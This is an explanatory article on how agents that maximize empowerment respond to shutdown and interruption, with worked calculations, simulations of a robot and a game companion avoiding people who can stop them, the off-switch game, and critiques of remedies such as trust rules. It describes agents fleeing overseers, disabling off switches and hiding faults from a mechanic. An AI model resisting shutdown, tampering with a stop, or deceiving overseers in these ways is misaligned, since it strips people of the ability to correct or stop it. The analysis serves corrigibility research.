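# Shutdown and interruption of empowerment-maximizing agents, and possible remedies

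## Empowerment, shutdown and interruption

Empowerment is a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. It can apply to an animal, a robot or a piece of software, because it requires only a set of actions, a set of observations and some account of how the world connects them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose motive for artificial agents. Designers usually write a separate motive for each task, such as a reward for clean floors for a robot that sweeps, but empowerment doesn't refer to any particular task. An agent that maximizes empowerment moves toward positions from which it could do many different things, whether or not it ever does them.

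An empowerment-maximizing agent has no options once it is switched off, and a person near the off switch makes the agent's future harder for it to control. Whether the agent therefore resists shutdown, and what a designer can do about it, depends on details that this summary leaves out, most of which concern time.

### The measure

The definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. Treat the agent's actions as a message and its later observation as the signal that arrives at the other end. The mutual information between the two is the average number of bits that the arriving signal carries about the message, and it depends on how often the sender uses each message. Channel capacity is the largest value that mutual information can take over all the ways of mixing the messages. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence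 of *n* actions to the observation that follows them:

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(O \mid s) - H(O \mid A, s) \big]$$

Here *s* is the agent's starting state, *A* is the sequence of *n* actions (*n* is called the horizon), *O* is the observation after the last action, and *p(a)* is the probability that the agent would pick sequence *a*. *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. The score is therefore high when many different observations are possible and the agent's choice of actions determines which one occurs.

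A robot on an open floor of square cells can step in four directions or stay put, and it senses which cell it is in. With one action, it can reach five cells. Without noise, the action fixes the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all five cells are equally likely, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that in a noiseless world with finitely many outcomes, empowerment is always the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. The robot can reach 13 cells in two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 in five (5.93 bits).

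Now let the wheels slip. The robot enters the cell it aimed for with probability 0.8 and each of the other four with probability 0.05. The same five cells are within reach, but even someone who knows the action is left with 1.12 bits of uncertainty about where the robot ends up. Subtract that from 2.32 and the robot has 1.20 bits. If the slipping gets so bad that every cell is equally likely whatever the robot does, its empowerment is zero, although it still ends up all over the floor. Variety without steering counts for nothing. (When the noise is less symmetrical there is no such shortcut, and researchers compute the capacity with an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.)

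An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the floor and computed a robot's five-step empowerment around it. If the robot senses the box's position, its empowerment rises as high as 7.79 bits near the box. If it senses only its own position, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because moving the box changes nothing the robot can sense.

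### Why the off state scores zero

A robot that is switched off has zero empowerment. The formula still ranges over the same five actions, but they all lead to the same observation, so there is only one distinguishable outcome, and log₂ 1 = 0. Empowerment is also zero if a camera keeps recording a busy room. The observations vary, but knowing the action removes none of the uncertainty about them, so the two entropy terms cancel. Zero is the lowest score any state can have, because mutual information cannot be negative.

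A robot that maximizes its own empowerment tends to avoid breakdown without being instructed to or penalized for dying, which Salge and Polani (2017) stress as an advantage in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. However, this depends on the agent's model of the world including a state in which it has no empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues include a predator in their model by assuming that all actions have the same effect after death, which makes empowerment zero. If the agent's model contains no off state, perhaps because nobody ever switched the agent off while it was learning, the agent treats the off switch like any other object and has no reason to avoid it.

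A robot's empowerment also depends on who controls its off switch. Suppose that four of the robot's actions move it and the fifth turns it off. "Off" is then a fifth distinguishable outcome, and the one-step score is still 2.32 bits. Salge and Polani give a similar example, in which an agent might favour a place where it *could* jump off a cliff while having no inclination to jump. Now suppose that a person switches the robot off half the time before its next observation, whatever the robot does. These shutdowns act as noise between the robot's actions and its observations, and they halve the score that the robot maximizes, to 1.16 bits. With *N* reachable outcomes and a probability *q* of shutdown, the capacity is (1 − *q*) log₂ *N*.

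### Scoring a state and choosing an action

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximizer in the formula as a device for scoring the state, not as a model of behaviour. The agent does not act out the maximizing mixture of actions, which would make it move about at random. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiker. A summit scores high because many trails lead down from it, and a hiker who maximizes empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, because walking down a trail uses up the options. The paper calls the capacity "potential empowerment" and reserves "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that an agent's actual behaviour achieves. Plain "empowerment" means the capacity.

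So the agent needs a separate rule for choosing. A greedy agent looks at each available action, works out the state it leads to (or the average over several possible states) and takes the action with the highest score. A planner adds up the scores of all the states it expects to pass through, and gives later ones less weight:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} E_n(s_t)\Big]$$

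where π is the agent's policy, its rule for picking an action in each state, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0 the planner is in effect greedy. With γ near 1 it gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

The agent therefore has two time settings. The horizon *n* is part of the score and sets how many steps of action one empowerment value covers. Planning depth is part of the rule for choosing and sets how far ahead the agent compares these values. An example shows why they need separate names. A robot stands between two doors. If it goes through the left door, it will have eight distinguishable outcomes one step ahead, worth 3 bits, but a person there will switch it off on the step after that, whatever it does. If it goes through the right door, it will have only four outcomes, worth 2 bits, but it will have four again at every later step,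 and nobody there will switch it off.

A greedy robot with a one-step horizon goes left and is shut down. With a two-step horizon, the left room scores zero because the second observation is the same whatever the robot does, so the robot goes right. A robot that keeps the one-step horizon but plans ahead also goes right when γ exceeds one third, because the left room is worth 3 bits in total and the right room is worth 2/(1 − γ). Either a longer horizon or planning ahead can make the robot avoid the person, so a designer who limits only one has not removed the incentive.

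A longer horizon also doesn't always help the agent distinguish between states. Salge and colleagues consider a maze of 100 squares and a horizon long enough to reach any square from any other. Every square then has an empowerment of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer one square to another.

The literature does not always separate the number of steps in the empowerment score from the length of the reward sum. *The Geometry of Empowerment* replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time governed by γ and also uses γ to discount the sum, so changing γ changes both. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives the two settings separate symbols, which is safer.

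### Where empowerment objectives are in use

Much of the recent work concerns assistance, where a machine maximizes somebody else's empowerment. Human empowerment is the same quantity as robot empowerment, but computed from the person's actions and sensors instead of the robot's. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to maximize a discounted sum of a person's effective empowerment and tested them in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Such an assistant has the advantage of not needing to guess the person's goals. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant writes the predictable stretches of code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

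There are doubts even about the objective of maximizing a person's empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study help to one person that comes at another's expense, and measure lost agency by the fall in empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximizing a person's empowerment can choose an interface with broad influence over things the person has no use for, instead of one that would let the person reach every goal they might have.

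Empowerment also serves as a reward for agents that have no task yet. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes how it is used to guide exploration and discover skills, and *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses it to prepare an agent before training on a particular task. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closest to building a full empowerment maximizer in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. They trained agents to maximize the discounted sum above, using an estimate of each state's empowerment and no other reward, in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft. After a billion steps, the agents reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, against about 5.5 for the best earlier method of this kind. They also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to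 survive too, but did not learn the more complex crafting.

That is good evidence that the objective can lead a trained agent to avoid death in practice, not only in theory. It is weaker evidence about shutdown, because nobody in Crafter can switch the agent off. The result also depends on computing empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. The researchers left out health because including it would have given the agent reason to learn skills that lower its health.

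Finally, measuring empowerment can help overseers monitor agents. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate effective empowerment from the transcripts of agents that browse websites and use tools. In one test, the agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could do its work. GPT-4o with a short memory found them in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones (the estimator is approximate, so it can fall below zero). An overseer could use such a jump to detect when an agent gains access to something. But a high estimate can be misleading. On one set of tasks, the model Qwen scored high largely because 40% of its runs strayed to outside websites.

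Song and colleagues measured empowerment in agents that were not trained to seek it, and tests of whether ordinary language models resist shutdown use models trained on other objectives. Neither is therefore evidence about agents trained to maximize empowerment.

### Shutdown, interruption and destruction

Shutdown means that a person or a safety mechanism puts the agent into the off state and it stays there. Destruction means that the agent permanently loses the same control through an accident or an attack, such as falling down the stairs or being killed by a zombie. Empowerment is zero from that moment on in both cases, and the formula does not include who caused the loss or why. The designer, however, wants the robot to avoid the stairs but not interfere with the off switch. A remedy that only makes the agent indifferent to zero empowerment would stop it from interfering with the switch,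 but would also remove its reason to avoid the stairs.

An interruption is a temporary stop or override, after which the agent resumes. How bad an interruption looks to the agent depends on both time settings. If the floor robot has a five-step horizon and is paused for the first three steps, it can reach only 13 cells instead of 61 in the remaining two, and its score falls from 5.93 bits to 3.70. A pause that covers all five steps reduces the score to zero, so a greedy agent cannot distinguish it from a shutdown.

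A planner can distinguish a pause from a permanent shutdown, at least if it discounts the future only slightly. Suppose the robot would otherwise collect 2.32 bits of empowerment at every step, calculated over a one-step horizon. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the robot loses 23.2 discounted bits if it is shut down now and 15.1 if it is paused for ten steps, about two thirds as much. At γ = 0.99, it loses 232 bits from the shutdown and 22.2 from the same pause, less than a tenth as much. A higher γ makes a pause less serious relative to a shutdown, but it increases the loss from both, and with it the effort that the agent could usefully spend on avoiding either.

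### The tests for a remedy

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is the usual starting point for judging remedies. It defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists outside correction, and it lists four minimum conditions. For a shutdown button, it adds requirements on the agent's objective, including that the agent should pursue its ordinary goal when the button has not been pressed. Together, the conditions and requirements give five tests when adapted to empowerment.

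1. The agent does not resist being stopped. Keeping out of the person's reach counts as resistance, as does disabling the switch.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive the person who decides. This cuts both ways: the agent should not talk the person out of pressing the button, nor provoke them into pressing it.
3. It keeps the switch working, and repairs a broken one or at least reports it.
4. It passes these properties on to any system it builds, and keeps them if it modifies itself.
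5. It remains useful while nobody is stopping it.

Soares and colleagues judge an agent by its incentives as well as its conduct, so an agent that would gain by blocking the shutdown button fails even if it has no means of doing so. They think it unwise to build a system that searches for ways around its restrictions, even if one expects the search to fail. They also show why the second test is hard to meet. If shutdown is worth too little to the agent, it gains by preventing a button press, and if shutdown is worth too much, it gains by causing one. Their attempt to balance the two is one of the schemes for compensating the agent. In 2015 they knew of no proposal that met all of their requirements.

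The fifth test, whether the agent remains useful, is needed because a machine that does nothing could pass the others by not resisting anyone. An empowerment maximizer has no ordinary task, so "useful" needs some interpretation. It can mean that the agent still keeps itself in working order and ready to act, or that it still increases the control that people around it have. A remedy may preserve usefulness in one sense and destroy it in the other.

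Some of the tests are also easier to settle in simulation than others. A grid simulation can show whether a robot flees from a person with a switch. It cannot show whether the robot would deceive that person if the model treats the person as a random walk, or whether the robot would pass anything on to a successor if none of its actions builds one.

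## A robot and a game companion that avoid people who can stop them

In two simulations, empowerment-maximizing agents kept out of reach of people who could stop them, which is the mildest way to resist being stopped. One agent was a robot with a safety stop, and the other was a companion character in a computer game. The avoidance was a side effect, since neither team was studying shutdown. The roboticists wanted general rules of conduct for machines around people, and the game researchers wanted a helpful companion.

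### The safety stop

Salge and Polani had earlier helped build a robot that followed a person around a room while keeping its own empowerment high, so it stayed away from walls and out of a narrow passage. The designers had programmed it directly to follow the person, and its model of the room left out how the person might move. In 2017, Salge and Polani simulated a simplified version of this set-up and added the person's movements to the model.

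The simulated robot moves around a flat floor with obstacles and senses only its own position. A safety mechanism turns it off whenever it is within a fixed distance of the person. The simulation uses 2,000 random paths covering the next three steps to predict where the person will go. Salge and Polani computed the robot's empowerment at each possible position and mapped the values, with dark for low and bright for high.

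The robot's empowerment is zero within the stop distance of a person. It is also low just outside that distance, because the person might step closer and stop the robot. A robot that moves toward higher empowerment therefore backs away from the person. Because the stop depends on distance, the robot can presumably act again once the person walks away, which makes the stop closer to an interruption than to a shutdown.

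Salge and Polani then changed only the prediction of how the person moves. The new, more accurate model predicts that the person will walk toward the upper left of the map. The dark area shifts with the predicted movement and contrasts more sharply with the bright area. The robot can also stay closer to the person without losing as much empowerment, if it stays behind them.

The floor robot from the previous section shows why the contrast sharpens. Its 2.32 bits of empowerment shrink in proportion to the risk of a stop. Suppose a person stands between two places where the robot could go. The person will step left or right, and will stop the robot if it is on that side. If the robot's model gives even odds for each direction, both places are worth 1.16 bits. If the model gives a 90% chance of a step to the left, the left place is worth 0.23 bits and the right place 2.09. The average is still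 1.16 bits, but the robot now has a stronger reason to go right, so better prediction of people makes it more efficient at avoiding them.

An unpredictable person lowers the robot's empowerment even without a safety stop. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, a 2013 forerunner of the safety-stop paper, Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two round agents on an open floor that bounce off each other without damage. One greedily maximized its four-step empowerment. For each position it considered, the simulation ran 625 possible sequences of turns ten times each. The other agent started out heading toward the maximizer, then either kept going straight or turned at random. Most of the maximizer's paths ended in a collision when the other agent went straight, but only three did when it turned at random.

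Collisions were harmless in both versions, so the difference comes from the noise that the other agent's random movements add. The score is the same whether the uncertainty lies in the other agent or in gaps in the maximizer's own model. Salge and Polani expect that a robot still learning how people behave might at first avoid them for this reason. More experience, or more regular behaviour by the people, would reduce that part of the avoidance, but neither would make the robot less likely to avoid a person who predictably presses the button.

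The 2013 experiment produced paths, which are good evidence that a greedy agent follows its empowerment map, but nobody in it could switch the agent off. The safety-stop simulation includes a way to stop the robot but produced no paths. Salge and Polani infer how a robot would behave from maps showing which places score higher. They did no training, and they supplied the model of the floor, the person and the stop in advance.

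The robot could avoid being stopped only by moving away. It had no action that covers the sensor, cuts the wiring or blocks the person's way, so the simulation cannot show whether it would tamper with the stop if it could. A simple calculation suggests that it sometimes would. In this example, the floor robot is in a dead end, a person at the only exit has an even chance of stopping it at each step, and the robot has an extra action that permanently disables the stop. Staying there is worth half as much with a working stop as with a disabled one, so a greedy robot disables the stop. On an open floor, it could score just as well by walking away. A robot that has only ever retreated may have done so because it had room, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do when cornered.

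### The person's control over the robot

Salge and Polani made another map of the same floor, this time of how much control the *person* has over the robot. They call this quantity human-to-robot transfer empowerment. In general, transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from one party's actions to the other party's sensors:

$$E_{H \to R}(s) = \max_{p(a^H)} I(A^H; O^R \mid s)$$

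where *A^H* is the person's sequence of actions and *O^R* is what the robot senses afterwards, in this case its own position.

The map has a slightly brighter ring around the person, at the stop distance. If a robot at that distance is about to roll forward, it stops where it is when the person steps toward it and ends up further on when the person steps back. The person's two choices lead to two different positions, which is one bit of control. The person's next step makes no difference elsewhere, because neither choice affects a robot far away, and a robot deep inside the circle stays off either way.

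The ring lies exactly where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall. Salge and Polani conclude that control of a shared variable is a limited resource, so if one party fully controls the robot's position, the other has no control over it. On this account, the robot is mainly avoiding places where someone else decides its position, and the person as such matters little.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), had already worked out when this conflict arises. They treat two agents as two senders who share one channel, with the next state of the world, *S*, as the received signal. If *r_A* and *r_B* are the amounts of information that the agents put into that state through their actions *A* and *B*, then

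$$r_A + r_B \le I(A, B; S)$$

If two people each have a switch for a lamp that is lit when exactly one switch is up, they have one bit of control between them, because the lamp is either on or off. One person controls the lamp completely if the other leaves their switch alone, but has no control if the other flips theirs at random and out of sight. If each person had their own lamp, both would have a full bit of control.

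In the researchers' corridor example, two agents can step left, step right or stay put but cannot share a tile. With two empty tiles between them, they have 3.17 bits of control in total, the most that two agents with three actions each can have. When they stand next to each other, the total falls to 2.5 bits, or 2.58 if they coordinate their moves. One agent's control therefore limits another's only where both act on the same thing, and a robot can gain a lot of control over other parts of the world without reducing anyone else's. But an off switch exists to make the robot's operation depend on both the robot and a person, so a designer cannot separate their control there without removing the switch.

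A robot that maximizes its own empowerment leaves the ring where a person can stop it, but one that maximized the person's control over it would move into the ring. Salge and Polani propose maximizing the person's control as a partial substitute for obedience. This objective would also give the robot a reason to keep the stop in working order, because a broken stop would leave the person with less control.

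But the reason is weak, as shown by another of their simulations, in which the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person. Transfer empowerment is now highest where the robot is in view but outside the stop distance, because steering the robot gives the person many more choices than deciding whether it halts or carries on. A robot with this objective would position itself where the person can steer it but cannot stop it.

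The measure also doesn't distinguish obedience from other consistent reactions. Salge and Polani note that it doesn't matter how the robot's actions correspond to the person's, as long as the robot responds in the same way each time. A robot that rolls two metres away whenever someone approaches meets this condition. The person could herd it around the building but never get close enough to switch it off.

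Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) have since generalized the link between control and responsiveness in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They define an agent's plasticity as the influence that its observations have on its actions, and prove that it equals the empowerment of the agent's environment. They also prove a conservation law: the information that actions and observations share over a period is the sum of the information flowing from actions to observations and the information flowing back. From this they derive that an agent's empowerment and its plasticity can be in tension. This suggests that the conflict in the two maps may not be specific to one simulated room. However, plasticity covers responses to everything the agent observes, not just to an overseer, so a robot that swerves at every shadow also counts as plastic.

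### The companion in the line of fire

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), wanted a companion for computer games that would help the player without a script for each situation. (An NPC is a non-player character, one that the computer controls.) Their companion looks at each action it could take and chooses the one with the highest weighted sum of three expected values:

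$$0.5\,\mathbb{E}[E_P] + 0.2\,\mathbb{E}[E_C] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[E_{C \to P}]$$

Here *E_P* is the player's empowerment, *E_C* is the companion's own, and *E_{C→P}* is transfer empowerment from the companion to the player. This transfer term runs in the opposite direction to the one in the robot's map and is meant to keep the companion close enough to be useful. The horizon is two actions. The researchers found the weights by trial and error.

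The game is a small dungeon crawler, in which characters move through rooms and corridors and fight enemies. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns. Each can take a step, shoot or do nothing, and a shot hits only characters within a certain range in the direction the shooter is facing. Characters die when their health points run out. The player's next action is unknown, so the companion averages over all the player's possible actions, weighting them equally.

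The researchers noticed the problem in a scene with no enemies, which they had set up to check that the companion would not block the player's way. It did well on that score, since it tended to stay close by but diagonal to the player. However, a map of the companion's own empowerment showed low values between the two characters, where the player could shoot it. The researchers write that the companion might flee from the player's shooting range, and they call this unnatural behaviour toward an ally. (In their later summary, Salge and Polani write that the companion *always* avoided standing in the player's direction. The original paper is more cautious, and it is the better guide.)

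The companion avoids the player because it assumes that the player is equally likely to take any available action. Suppose that the player has six actions: four steps, a shot and doing nothing. If the companion has one health point left and stands in the line of fire, its model gives it a one in six chance of being killed on the player's next turn. A place worth 3 bits then has an expected value of only 2.5, so any safe place worth more than 2.5 bits is better for the companion's own empowerment. This is true even if the player never fires or wants to. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, reversed the method to create enemies that reduce the player's empowerment, again modelling the player as choosing at random.

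The evidence is weaker here than for the colliding agents. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton judged the companion by looking at maps and watching a handful of scenes, and they left tests with human players for later. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, tested the same kind of character in 39,240 runs on 120 maps, with an algorithm as the player. The hostile version lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but the supportive version did not behave supportively. This result casts doubt on how helpful the companion is, but it is little evidence about the avoidance, which follows from how empowerment is calculated.

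### Trust

To stop the companion from avoiding the player, Guckelsberger and colleagues gave it what they call trust. Before the companion averages over the player's possible actions, it removes those that would probably end all its empowerment. Let *s* be the state just before the player's move and *s′* a state that could follow it. The companion ignores action *a* if all three of these conditions hold:

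$$p(s' \mid s, a) > \tau, \qquad E_C(s) > 0, \qquad E_C(s') = 0$$

The threshold τ keeps actions that have only a small chance of killing the companion, since these might benefit the player a great deal. The comparison covers only the player's move, so deaths caused by enemies still count. This rule raises the expected value of standing in the player's line of fire, so the companion has less reason to leave.

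Unlike the empowerment formula, the trust rule depends on who causes the loss. A robot whose model left out only its overseer's use of the off switch would still keep away from the stairs. It would also have no reason to talk the overseer out of pressing the switch, because in its model the overseer never presses it.

This trust rule is flawed because it deletes being switched off from the agent's predictions without changing how the agent values it. An indifference term instead keeps the event in the predictions and changes its value to the agent. The deletion does little harm in a game, since a player who benefits from a companion rarely has cause to shoot it. But the rule assumes that a well-meaning person never presses the off button, and a well-meaning overseer will sometimes have excellent reasons to switch a robot off, perhaps because it is malfunctioning or about to hurt someone.

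When the overseer does intend to press the off switch, the trusting agent's predictions are wrong, and any improvement in them brings the avoidance back. Suppose the floor robot can stay near the overseer, where it can reach five cells, or move to a corner, where it can reach four. If it trusts the overseer not to stop it, staying gives it 2.32 bits of empowerment and the corner gives it 2, so it stays. If it learns from experience that the overseer stops it 30% of the time, staying gives it only 1.63 bits, so it goes to the corner. Guckelsberger and colleagues recommend learning how the player really behaves, which would improve a game companion. In a robot with an off switch, the same learning would remove the protection in the very cases where people use the switch. To keep the protection, a designer would have to prevent the robot from learning how often its overseer stops it, which it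 can easily observe.

Their other suggestion is even less suitable for this purpose. They propose weighting each of the player's actions by how much it changes empowerment, so that the companion expects helpful actions more often than harmful ones. An agent with such a model would be overconfident about people in general, not only about the switch.

Salge and colleagues had described the same technique in reverse in 2013. To make an agent avoid all collisions, they suggest, a designer can change its model so that collisions appear to break it. In both cases the designer steers the agent by giving it a false model of the world. A false danger makes the agent too careful, and a robot whose model contains no stops has no reason to put down a heavy load before someone stops it, or to avoid starting a job that would be dangerous to leave half done. Salge and Polani also note that a kill switch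 can cause harm if the robot is performing a vital function at the time.

The trust rule also fails the test of keeping the switch working. If the agent's model predicts that nobody will ever press the switch, a working switch and a broken one lead to the same future, so the agent won't give up even a fraction of a bit of empowerment to repair it. The agent has no reason to disable the switch deliberately, but it may do so by accident. If pushing a crate in front of the stop sensor lets a robot reach two more cells, the robot will push it there, because its score includes no penalty for blocking the sensor. It likewise has no reason to build an off switch into a successor.

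As worded, the rule removes only actions that reduce empowerment to zero. It therefore removes a permanent shutdown from the floor robot's predictions, but not a pause that covers only part of the horizon, because such a pause leaves the robot with some empowerment. The robot would still avoid a person who might pause it, but not one who might shut it down permanently.

Even in the game, the rule covers only the player's next move. Guckelsberger and colleagues apply it when the companion averages over the states it might reach, but not when it calculates empowerment for each of those states, where the player may still shoot at random. They say future versions would have to extend the coordination into that calculation. Salge and Polani's summary is consistent with this limit, since it describes the trusting companion as less inclined to flee but does not claim that it stopped fleeing.

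### People who repair or feed the agent

A person can also raise an agent's empowerment. Salge and Polani mention feeding, repairing and healing, and expect that an agent would then move toward people instead of away from them, but they did not simulate this. The closest result in these experiments comes from the 2013 collision model, where two agents that started out overlapping rebounded apart at speed. This raised the maximizer's empowerment by letting it reach more places, and the gain was larger when the other agent was predictable.

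An agent will approach a person who might either repair it or stop it if the chance of repair is high enough. Suppose the floor robot has a damaged wheel and can reach five cells, but a mechanic could repair it so that it reaches 13. The repair would raise its empowerment from 2.32 bits to 3.70. If the mechanic might instead switch it off, with probability *q*, its expected empowerment after the visit is (1 − *q*) × 3.70 bits, which is more than 2.32 as long as *q* is below about 37%. A robot that badly needs a repair will therefore accept a considerable risk of shutdown, even without a trust assumption and with an accurate model of the mechanic.

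A designer could use this by placing the charging point next to the off switch, so that the robot regularly comes within reach. But the attraction is unreliable. According to Salge and Polani, the benefit must fall within the period that the agent's model covers. A robot with a three-step horizon and a battery that lasts an hour gains nothing from a charger until the battery is almost empty. Until then, the person affects the robot's score only by being able to stop it. Salge and Polani expect a robot that maximizes only its own empowerment to drift away from people over time if it gets no benefit from them.

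Being drawn to the mechanic also does not change the robot's preference about the switch. It comes for the repair despite the risk of shutdown, and it would do better with a mechanic who repairs it and never switches it off. The robot therefore gains from influencing the mechanic if it can, for example by showing the damaged wheel while hiding the fault that would justify a shutdown.

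## The off-switch game played by an empowerment maximizer

The agents in the two simulations could avoid being stopped only by keeping their distance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can also disable its off switch. It finds conditions under which the robot has good reason not to do so, but an empowerment maximizer in the same game lacks that reason.

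### The original game

A robot is considering an action, *a*, that is worth some amount *U_a* to a person. The robot has the same goal as the person but has only a probability distribution over *U_a*. It moves first. It can bypass the person and act at once, for example by disabling the switch, or it can propose the action and wait, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person, who knows *U_a*, either lets it act or switches it off.

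Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, the gain from waiting over the next best choice is

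$$\Delta = \min\{\, \mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a > 0]\Pr(U_a > 0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a < 0]\Pr(U_a < 0) \,\}$$

In the example, the gain is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the person.

Waiting benefits the robot only because the person's decision depends on *U_a*. If the person pressed the switch at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike. A robot that models the person as a chance event never does better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two choices.

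Even a helpful robot doesn't always defer. If it is certain of *U_a*, it has no reason to wait for a person who might make a mistake. The researchers think it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that private information can have a similar effect. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (−1), but new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5).

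If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75. Under the best joint plan, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is rational and both want the same thing.

### Why a press carries no news for the agent

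Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that no goal variable appears in the empowerment formula, so an empowerment maximizer has no *U_a* to learn about. Pressing the off switch may show the agent that somebody is unhappy with it, but does not change how the agent ranks any two states.

The agent can still be unsure about the world, so it might in principle learn something about its own prospects from a press. Let *U_a* be the empowerment the agent will have if it goes ahead. Being off is worth 0, as in the original game. But empowerment is never negative, so the second term in the formula for Δ is zero, and so is Δ. Even a perfectly informed person who pressed the switch only for the agent's own good would never have a reason to press it. The agent is at best indifferent between waiting and disabling the switch, and it does better to disable the switch if the person might press it for any other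 reason while the agent still has some empowerment to lose.

Unlike a permanent shutdown, a temporary interruption can preserve an agent's future control. If a person pauses a robot that is about to fall down the stairs, the robot loses a few steps of control and keeps the rest. An agent that doesn't know the building well might therefore benefit if someone who knows it better can pause it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that human override is bad for nearly any agent that treats its goal as settled, but makes an exception for agents that expect the override to correct them, either about the goal or about their mistakes in pursuing it. An empowerment maximizer can benefit only from the second kind of correction, and only if it is switched on again afterwards, so it has no reason to accept a pause that protects only someone else.

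Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a shutdown request can also matter to an agent that cares about people, because the request is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous and because the agent may prefer obeying a request to defying it. Thorstad is responding to Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad doubts that an agent that respects human preferences would satisfy this assumption once someone has asked it to shut down. An empowerment maximizer does satisfy it, because its score depends on the states it reaches and not on how it treated the button. Thorstad's objection therefore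 doesn't apply to empowerment maximizers, though it may hold for assistants.

### Sixteen outcomes

To see how much the switch reduces the agent's empowerment, suppose the agent has a horizon of one step and 16 actions, each leading to a different observation. "Off" is a seventeenth observation, which is the same whichever action the agent took. With the switch disabled, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

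Now suppose the switch works and a person presses it with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, in which each message has a 0.1 probability of arriving blank and otherwise arrives intact. The agent's empowerment is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 bits, so it gains 0.4 bits by disabling the switch.

Suppose instead that the person watches what the agent does and presses the switch after any of four particular actions. Those four actions all lead to "off", while the other 12 lead where they did before. That makes 13 distinguishable outcomes, or 3.70 bits.

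Finally, suppose that nobody else can reach the switch and the agent has a 17th action, which turns the agent off. The agent then has 17 distinguishable outcomes, or 4.09 bits, which is slightly more than it has with no working switch.

| Who controls the switch | Empowerment (bits) | Gain from disabling it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (disabled) | 4.00 | – |
| A person, who presses at random 10% of the time | 3.60 | 0.40 |
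| A person, who presses after 4 of the 16 actions | 3.70 | 0.30 |
| The agent | 4.09 | −0.09 |

The agent loses from a switch that others control, not from a switch as such. How they use it also matters. If the agent chose among its 16 actions equally often, the person with the fixed rule would switch it off a quarter of the time and the random person only a tenth of the time, yet the fixed rule costs it less. If the rule covered only one action, it would cost nothing, because "off" would simply replace the outcome that the action used to have. An overseer who follows a clear rule therefore gives the agent less reason to tamper than one who presses rarely but unpredictably. (The one-step score is generous to "off", however, since it counts it as an outcome like any other although nothing can follow it. With a longer horizon the loss grows.)

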